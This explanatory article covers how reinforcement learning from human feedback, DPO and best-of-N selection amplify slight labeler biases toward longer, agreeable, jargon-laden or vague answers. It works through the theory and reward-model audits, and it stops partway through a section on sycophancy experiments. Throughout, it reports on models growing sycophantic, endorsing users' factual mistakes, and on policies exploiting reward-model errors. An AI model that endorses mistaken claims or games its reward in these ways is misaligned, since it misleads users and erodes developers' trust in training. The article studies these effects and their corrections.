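# How Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Small Biases in Preference Data, and Whether Output Statistics Can Reveal It

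## How preference labels shape a model's behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training to turn a model that already writes fluent text into an assistant whose answers people like. The judgments reflect the judges' habits as well as their sense of quality. If the judges slightly prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, the trained model can show that trait much more than their slight preference would suggest.

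Length is the easiest trait to measure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between two answers to the same open-ended question. People chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. In the experiment, the model's answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before RLHF and 230 after.

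In the November 2022 post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) called the model "often excessively verbose" and gave two causes. The first was a bias in the labels, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The second was over-optimization during training on those labels, which means optimizing an imperfect measure of quality so hard that the measure keeps rising while quality does not. OpenAI did not say how much each contributed.

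### From raw text to a preferred answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further with RLHF and other methods, wrote two sentences about Bush and his terms of office, then stopped.

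In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on example conversations so that the model learns the question-and-answer format. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote both sides of these conversations. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, a fixed baseline for measuring what preference training changes.

Then developers collect preference data by asking someone which of two or more answers to a prompt x is better. Each record holds the prompt, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻, but not the reason for the choice. If a labeler picked an answer because it was correct, and it was also longer, the record is the same as if the labeler had picked it for its length.

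A reward model turns these records into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). The predicted chance depends only on the difference between the two scores: a difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. If the score difference depended only on which answer was longer, a 55.7% chance of choosing the longer answer would correspond to a lead of about 0.23. But a real reward model takes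 the whole text as input, and the formula doesn't limit the effect of length to 0.23.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Most of the earlier studies used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Many repetitions follow. Left to itself, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

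maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the policy π produces, measured in nats. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective this way, with β as the optimization pressure, so a larger β makes training push harder toward reward. Many other papers use β for the penalty coefficient itself, so in those papers a larger β weakens the push toward reward.

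The KL penalty does little to stop a change in one trait. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers have the trait, and those answers score 0.23 higher on average than answers without it. Raising the rate to 50%, with everything else about the answers unchanged, adds 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of 0.087 nats. Singhal and colleagues set the penalty coefficient at 0.04 in their standard runs, which makes the penalty about 0.0035, less than a tenth of the gain. The exact optimum, which reweights the reference model's answers by an exponential of their reward, has a rate well above 50% in this example. Real training is more complicated, and a trait's reward gap varies from prompt to prompt, but the arithmetic makes the WebGPT result less strange.

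Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. As Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, it starts from the Bradley-Terry loss and replaces the reward with a quantity that comes from the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( (1/β) · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))] )

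Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The policy learns only from the stored comparisons and writes no new answers during training. Park and colleagues found that it still doesn't stay close to the data, at least in answer length.

Best-of-N does not change the model's parameters. For each prompt, it draws N answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, so N replaces β as the measure of optimization pressure. In the extreme case where the score depends only on the trait, and 30% of answers have it, best-of-4 returns an answer with the trait 76% of the time, because all four answers lack it with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%.

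RLHF is now one of several methods used in the later part of training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists three: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers in areas such as mathematics where a program can check them. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, so one would expect it to affect verbosity, sycophancy (endorsing or flattering the user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment) and hedging (vague or heavily qualified answers).

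### Three baselines for amplification

Amplification is a rise in a trait above its level in some baseline, so whether a trait counts as amplified can depend on the baseline chosen. The following example uses invented numbers, and the trait is endorsing a user's mistaken claim.

| Where the answers come from | Share that endorse the claim |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 30% |
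| Preferred answers in the data | 55% |
| Policy after preference training | 50% |

The policy endorses mistaken claims five times as often as the pretrained model and 20 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned model, but less often than the preferred answers do. Two researchers could both count correctly and still disagree, one reporting strong amplification and the other none, because they compared the policy with different baselines.

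Comparing the policy with the fine-tuned model isolates the effect of preference training, and Shapira and colleagues use this comparison in their formal definitions. A comparison with the pretrained model is harder to interpret because it also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, and because a pretrained model continues text, so its trait rate depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Comparing the policy with the preferred answers tests whether it does more than imitate them. A policy that merely imitated them would show the trait 55% of the time, so partial imitation is enough to explain a rate of 50% but not 80%. This test is fair only if the policy's answers and the preferred answers respond to similar prompts.

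In the WebGPT experiment, the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 100 tokens before reinforcement learning and 230 after. The answers in the dataset averaged 169, counting preferred and rejected together, so part of the increase only brought the model up to the length of its data. Singhal and colleagues don't report a separate average for the preferred answers, but for it to reach 230, the rejected answers would have to average about 108. That is unlikely, given that labelers chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, so the policy's answers very probably became longer than the average preferred answer too.

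Park and colleagues report average answer lengths for two other datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Both gaps are small, and the one in the dialogues is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in answer length. Yet after DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long on average, which imitation cannot explain because they were longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers.

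### Frequency and intensity

A trait can grow by appearing in more answers or by appearing more strongly in each. Suppose 100 answers are each scored from 0 (no agreement with the user) to 1 (full endorsement). Before training, 20 answers score 0.5 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.10. If training doubles the number of mildly agreeing answers to 40, the average rises to 0.20. The average also rises to 0.20 if training leaves the number at 20 but turns mild agreement into full endorsement. Counting the answers that show any agreement would reveal only the first change, and the average can't be used to distinguish the two because it rises equally in both cases.

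Shapira and colleagues define agreement as a score from 0 to 1, which can capture both how often a model agrees and how warmly. For much of the theory and for the experiments, they reduce the score to a yes-or-no indicator, so their empirical results measure only how often the model agrees. Length is naturally a matter of degree, since every answer has some length, and counting how often answers are long requires setting a threshold. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of policies trained against several reward models at once, reports growth in both frequency and degree. One textual pattern spread to roughly half of all outputs, and separately, average length doubled.

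### Why the shift is hard to catch

Developers commonly test a reward model by counting how often it predicts the labeler's choice on comparisons kept out of its training. This test covers the kinds of answers the dataset contains, including those that endorse a mistaken claim, which in practice can appear among both the preferred and the rejected answers. A policy's share of such answers can therefore rise from 30% to 50% without any of them falling outside the range where developers checked the reward. Each is a plausible reply that the fine-tuned model might also have given, so a filter that looks for unfamiliar text would not catch it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways in which training raises reward without raising quality, classifies sycophancy as a case where the policy exploits features that correlate with reward in the training data itself.

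That holds for moderate shifts but not for large ones. Park and colleagues found that many of their DPO model's answers had lengths well outside the range of the preference data, and a simple length limit would flag each of those answers individually. For traits that are harder to count, developers might train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an answer is unlike the training data. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles can miss a bias that their members share. All the members agreed that the exploited features made answers better, even where the outputs had become very different from the reward models' training data. The paper's proposed explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training examples.

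A check on the original preference data can also miss a bias that appears in other answers. Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward of their DPO models for the answers in the preference dataset and found little or no relation to length. For answers generated by the trained policies, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in that reward.

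## Theory of how optimization enlarges a slight preference

The RLHF objective weighs reward against distance from the reference model, and exactly one policy maximizes it. The formula for that policy shows how much more common a trait would become if training reached the optimum. The increase depends on the optimization pressure β and the reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of answers without it, on the same prompt.

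### The ideal policy

For a prompt x, take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by an exponential of its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the average of exp(β r(x, y)) over the reference model's answers. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = (1/β) · [log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + log Z(x)]. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, for any policy π, leaves

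E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the unique maximum is at π = π*, where that term is zero.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects it to the Boltzmann (or Gibbs) distribution in statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

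If one answer scores Δ higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(βΔ). Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The examples here use the Bradley-Terry scale, on which a difference in reward equals the log-odds of the labelers' choice.

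### A 55% preference, worked through

Suppose a user makes a mistaken claim, and labelers compare a mixed pair of answers, one that agrees with the claim and one that corrects it. Labelers choose the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs, so the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. For now, assume that all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 0.25, and each unit of β multiplies those odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22.

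| Optimization pressure β | Agreement rate of the ideal policy |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

At β = 1, the labelers' preference multiplies the odds by 1.22. At β = 10, it multiplies them by 1.22 ten times, or by about 7.4 in total. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.04, which corresponds to β = 25. At that value the formula gives 97%, provided that the rewards are on the Bradley-Terry scale and training reaches the optimum.

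Imitating the preferred answers would produce almost none of this amplification. If both answers in every pair come from the reference model, only 32% of pairs contain one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. In most of the other pairs, both answers correct the user, so the preferred answers agree with the user only 22% of the time overall. Even at β = 1, the ideal policy agrees slightly more often than that.

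### The covariance theorem

Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, so agreeing answers don't all have the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove a result that needs no such assumption. Let g(x, y) be any bounded measure of a trait. Then, for each prompt,

average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

with the covariance taken over the reference model's answers. The proof takes two steps. Under π*, the average of g is the reference model's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the reference model's average of g leaves the definition of a covariance in the numerator. A trait grows exactly when answers that show more of it tend to have larger exponential weights. In principle, then, developers could predict the direction before any training, by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them.

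For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, and that a share p of the reference model's answers have, the change in the rate becomes

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among answers without it. Equivalently, the odds of the trait are multiplied by m₁/m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50% and is zero when the reference model always or never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, would show almost no amplification. That is right for weak optimization, but strong optimization can still produce a large increase. With a reward gap of 0.20, an agreement rate of 1% becomes 7% at β = 10 and 36% at β = 20. A low starting rate keeps the early change small in percentage points, but the odds grow by the same factor as they would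 from any other starting rate.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the rate is approximately β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap). For the worked example at β = 1, this gives 0.16 × 0.20, or 3.2 percentage points, while the exact change is 3.4. The corresponding theorem shows that if the covariance between trait and reward is positive on average across a set of prompts, the trait's average level rises for every β up to some limit β₀. The theorem does not give a value for β₀.

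Averaging the gap over prompts can also give a misleading estimate of the shift's size. Suppose the gap is +0.6 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, so the average is still 0.20. Starting from 20% everywhere, the ideal policy at β = 10 agrees in 99% of its answers to the first half and 3% to the second. The overall rate is 51%, instead of the 65% that a uniform gap of 0.20 would produce. More optimization pressure barely changes that rate, because it is already close to the share of prompts with a positive gap. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found positive gaps on a minority of prompts.

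### Choosing the best of N answers

A similar theorem holds for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, best-of-N changes the average of g by N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where the covariance is again taken over the reference model's answers. This result is exact and doesn't assume that training has converged.

This formula depends only on the ranking of answers. If reward depended on agreement alone, an initial agreement rate of 20% would therefore rise to 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16, whether the reward gap was 0.20 or 0.0002.

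A real reward model also scores other qualities, such as correctness and clarity, so a correcting answer can win on those. If these qualities are unrelated to agreement and add normally distributed variation to the reward, with a standard deviation of 1, the agreement rates drop to about 23% at N = 4 and 26% at N = 16. A lead of 0.20 is small compared with that variation, so it seldom decides which candidate has the highest reward.

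The same variation doesn't weaken the ideal RLHF policy at a given β, because it multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. It could still matter indirectly. If other qualities were also pulling the policy away from the reference model, a developer who caps the total KL divergence would have to use a smaller β.

### Traits that vary in degree

A trait such as length calls for a different calculation. Suppose a trait t follows a normal distribution among the reference model's answers, with variance σ². Each unit of t adds c to the reward, and the other rewarded qualities are unrelated to t. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(βct) produces another normal curve with the same variance, and its mean has moved by

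β × c × σ²

The variance takes the place of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a yes-or-no trait. If the reference model's answers all had nearly the same length, optimization would have little to select from.

Suppose that, when two answers differ in length by one standard deviation, labelers choose the longer one 55% of the time. Then cσ = 0.20, and the average length increases by 0.20 standard deviations for each unit of β. At β = 10, the average has risen by two standard deviations, to a length that only 2.3% of the reference model's answers exceeded.

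Actual answer lengths aren't normally distributed. If the distribution had a long upper tail, the shift would be larger than this, because the exponential weights are largest in the tail. The shift would be smaller if the reward leveled off beyond a certain length.

### From labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels using a mixed-pair bias statistic, B(x). For each mixed pair, which contains one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, let P be the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing one. B(x) is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs in which both answers come from the reference model. It excludes pairs of two agreeing or two correcting answers because they give no direct information about which kind labelers prefer. If the labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the reward gap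 equals B(x).

In the worked example, P was 0.55 for every mixed pair. When P varies, labelers can choose agreement in most mixed pairs even though the average log-odds are negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful, and labelers prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are absurd flattery, which labelers prefer only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, which brings the average log-odds down to −0.09 and makes the reward gap negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when labelers choose agreement in nearly all mixed pairs.

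Such a negative gap offers little protection, though. In the flattery example, agreement stays below its reference rate only while β is less than about 0.1. Above that value, the exponential weights have mostly eliminated the absurd answers, and the tactful ones still score higher than the corrections. Agreement that starts at 20% reaches 93% at β = 10.

People's choices may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. For that case there is a weaker guarantee:

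reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With B(x) = 0.20 and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the guarantee holds only if the average error is below 3.2 percentage points. A slight bias therefore needs a very accurate reward model before the bound says anything about the gap's direction. Shapira and colleagues also construct a set of four answers with inconsistent preferences, where B(x) is +0.32 and the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07.

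The bias in the labels can come from only some of the labelers, and from something other than a taste for agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labelers who work under sustained stress and may come to favor emotionally validating answers. In one of their scenarios, stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing such an answer in those labels by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for these answers rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward difference grows by 0.12. At β = 25, that would multiply the odds of the favored answer by about 20. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such an effect among RLHF labelers.

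Their calculation shows that collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove a lean that many labelers share. The additional labels make that lean easier for the reward model to learn. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. The correlation makes the estimated preference less precise, but the three-point shift remains with or without it.

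### When more pressure reverses the direction

A positive reward gap doesn't guarantee that a trait keeps growing. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which the trait grows under weak optimization and declines under strong optimization. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Among the correcting answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1%, which are outstanding, have a reward of 3. The average gap favors agreement by 0.97. From a starting rate of 20%, agreement rises to 36% at β = 1, then falls to 27% at β = 2 and 6% at β = 3. At β = 3, each outstanding correction has about 400 times the weight of an agreeing answer, which more than offsets its rarity.

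Conversely, a few very high-scoring agreeing answers can raise the agreement rate even if corrections score better on average, much as the tactful answers did in the flattery example. To predict the effect of strong optimization, we therefore need to know the top of each group's reward distribution. This is hard to learn from a modest sample, because the outstanding corrections in this example make up less than 1% of all the reference model's answers.

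### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

The same theory yields a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to π*, in KL divergence, among those that agree with false claims no more often than the reference model does. Standard RLHF arrives at that policy if developers subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false claim:

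λ*(x) = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

In the worked example, the penalty is 0.20, which exactly cancels the reward gap. In the example with outstanding corrections, the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1 and zero at β = 3, where agreement is already falling. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections, so whatever else the reward model has learned about good answers keeps its effect within each group.

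Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute, and the values might not work for new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average agreement rate at the reference model's level. With this penalty, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. Neither version removes sycophancy that the reference model already had.

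Both versions also need a program that detects agreement reliably during training. Detection is difficult when a user only implies a view, or when an answer supports the view through selective framing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

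### Preference collapse

A policy can also end up more one-sided than the labelers because the reference model was one-sided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with a case that has no KL penalty. If 51% of labelers prefer one answer and 49% the other, the policy with the highest average reward gives the first answer every time.

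With the penalty in place, the odds between two answers are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds raised to the power β. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the labelers' split only if the reference model is evenly divided between the two answers. Xiao and colleagues give the example of people who prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30% and a model that favors apples by 90% to 10%. At β = 1, a reference model that chose apples 79% of the time would produce that result. If the reference model gives one answer almost no probability, so does the policy, however many people prefer that answer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and it occurs even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

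They attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a related loss of variety to reward maximization itself, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula is consistent with both accounts, since the policy's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus β times the difference in reward. A stronger penalty limits the reward's contribution and preserves any preference the reference model already had. If the reference model is the baseline, only the reward's contribution counts as amplification.

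*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, the ideal policy does too at any finite β. This rules out total collapse, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion is still missing for practical purposes.

To see whether reference models are lopsided enough for this to matter, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The relative probability of the two answers was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread more evenly. They suspect that differences in length explain the extreme probabilities, since a text's probability shrinks with every added token. This is weaker evidence about traits than it may look, because a trait's rate is the sum of the probabilities of many texts, and two individual texts can have very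 different probabilities even if their traits are equally common.

Their remedy replaces most of the pull toward the reference model with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. On Llama-2-7B, with a penalty coefficient of 1, this lowered the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average answer grew from 108 tokens under standard RLHF to 254. The bonus may be partly responsible for the added length, because it is larger for improbable texts, and long texts are improbable.

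### Typicality bias

The two sources of one-sidedness can also combine, if labelers prefer the kind of text that the reference model already tends to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological research in which people like familiar, easily processed material more. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

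plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · exp(β · r_true(x, y))

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. If two answers are equally useful and the reference model splits 60% to 40% between them, an exponent of 3 turns the split into 77% to 23%. A preference for agreement can make a trait common even if most of the reference model's answers lack it, whereas typicality bias reinforces whatever was already probable. Typicality bias would therefore spread a stock disclaimer only if the reference model already tended to write one.

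Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Answers that were more probable under a pretrained model still received higher helpfulness ratings, with α estimated at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base.

These estimates have two limitations. First, equally correct answers may differ in clarity, and if familiar wording is clearer, part of α reflects quality rather than bias. Second, the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls as the answer gets longer. Taken literally, the formula would therefore favor short answers, but the WebGPT labelers preferred longer ones. The data support a positive α, but substituting 0.57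 into the exponent would not give the size of the effect.

Not every trained model loses variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, a model's outputs can be more varied than the texts it should match, though the paper's experiments concern supervised fine-tuning. Where variety does shrink, much of it may be recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. This is consistent with training making alternatives less likely without erasing them.

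### Where real training departs from the ideal

The formulas assume a fixed reward, unlimited preference data and training that converges fully. If any of these assumptions fails, the shift can be larger or smaller than they predict.

Developers may train in several rounds, each time using the latest policy as the new reference model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, which are used mostly to generate images, notes that repeatedly updating the reference can make the exponential weighting accumulate. If the reward stays the same, two rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 10, and the agreement rate in the worked example ends at 65% instead of 41%. If developers collect fresh comparisons between rounds, the reward gap may change, since labelers who see constant agreement might start to penalize it.

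A reward model trained on limited data makes errors that strong optimization can exploit. OpenAI named this over-optimization as one cause of ChatGPT's verbosity. A gap measured on the reference model's answers may then be a poor predictor of the rewards that drive the later part of training.

Training that stops early will usually produce a smaller shift than the formula gives. The theory also treats every prompt separately, whereas an actual network uses the same parameters for all prompts. A habit that earns reward on some prompts, such as agreeing with the user, can therefore spread to others where the reward doesn't favor it, and the theorems don't account for this.

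DPO has the same ideal policy, but many policies fit a finite dataset of comparisons equally well while giving very different probabilities to answers outside it. The formula doesn't determine which of these policies training will reach, so it doesn't by itself explain the very long answers that Park and colleagues observed.

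## What preference data and reward models favor

The covariance theorem links a trait's growth to its reward, so researchers can look for a bias before training a policy. They can count how often labelers chose answers with the trait, or compare a reward model's scores on pairs of answers that differ mainly in that trait.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) audited five features: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In ordinary data, a longer answer often also has more lists and more information, so we can't tell which of these earned it a high score from the reward model. To separate these effects, they built counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ mainly in the feature under study.

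GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so both texts had whatever traces GPT-4o's rewriting leaves.

Each feature had 100 prompts. The prompts for length, structure and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The sycophancy prompts were generated questions that express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness prompts asked about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, but the vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those.

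Four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters then scored the same pairs. Their developers had trained all four on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues report each model's skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs where the version with more of the feature scores higher, and miscalibration is the share where the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

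The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The reward models also preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If their choices on jargon were unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of pairs at these rates, so the reward models predicted people's choices on jargon no better than chance.

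The pattern was different for the other two features, lists and sycophancy. Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and their choices differed in only 12.6% of pairs. In the sycophancy comparisons, people chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models chose it slightly less often. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Replacing human labelers with such judges could therefore produce data that favors agreeable responses much more strongly.

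The length result is compatible with the WebGPT data, where people slightly preferred longer answers. Longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, which people can like even if they dislike padding. GPT-4o was told to make each answer longer and change nothing else, which mostly adds padding. A reward model that has learned to value length itself will reward longer answers whether they add information or padding.

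### How the labels lean

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, those rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.64 for lists and 0.18 for jargon. If a reward model learned these gaps, the ideal policy at β = 10 would raise lists from 20% of answers to more than 99%, and jargon from 20% to 59%. These figures are only a rough guide, since the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

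The reward models' skew toward lists is 89.5%, compared with 65.5% in the labels, but this doesn't show that their bias is stronger, because skew measures only how often one version scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned the labelers' bias exactly would score the list version higher every time if nothing else differed. A skew in the opposite direction from people's, as with length, is better evidence that a reward model has gone wrong.

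Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 for the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn subtle patterns in the training data into exaggerated preferences. This fits their data on jargon well, since the labels slightly favored jargon and people disliked it once it was isolated. It fits length less well, because the correlation in the training data was about the same as in people's votes on the rewritten pairs, which went against the longer version. A simple preference for length in the labels therefore can't explain why the reward models favored it. Perhaps the models associated length with another feature that labelers did reward.

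### Correcting the reward model with added data

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer showed a feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the altered answer labeled as rejected, so the feature appeared only in the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

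| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer version less often, but their agreement with people barely increased. If all the changed choices went from the longer version to the shorter one, about two in five of them moved away from what people had chosen. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had not favored the feature more than people did before the correction, so there was no excess to remove.

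Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together also worked, but it lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

One weakness is that the same kind of GPT-4o rewriting produced both the training examples and the test pairs. The reward models may have learned to recognize only GPT-4o's way of making text vague, and a policy under training could make text vague in other ways.

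### Agreement with a user's mistake

The sycophancy pairs in that audit concern the tone an answer takes toward an opinion. Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap for agreement with factual mistakes. They took questions from datasets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's previous answer and asks whether it is sure.

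For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

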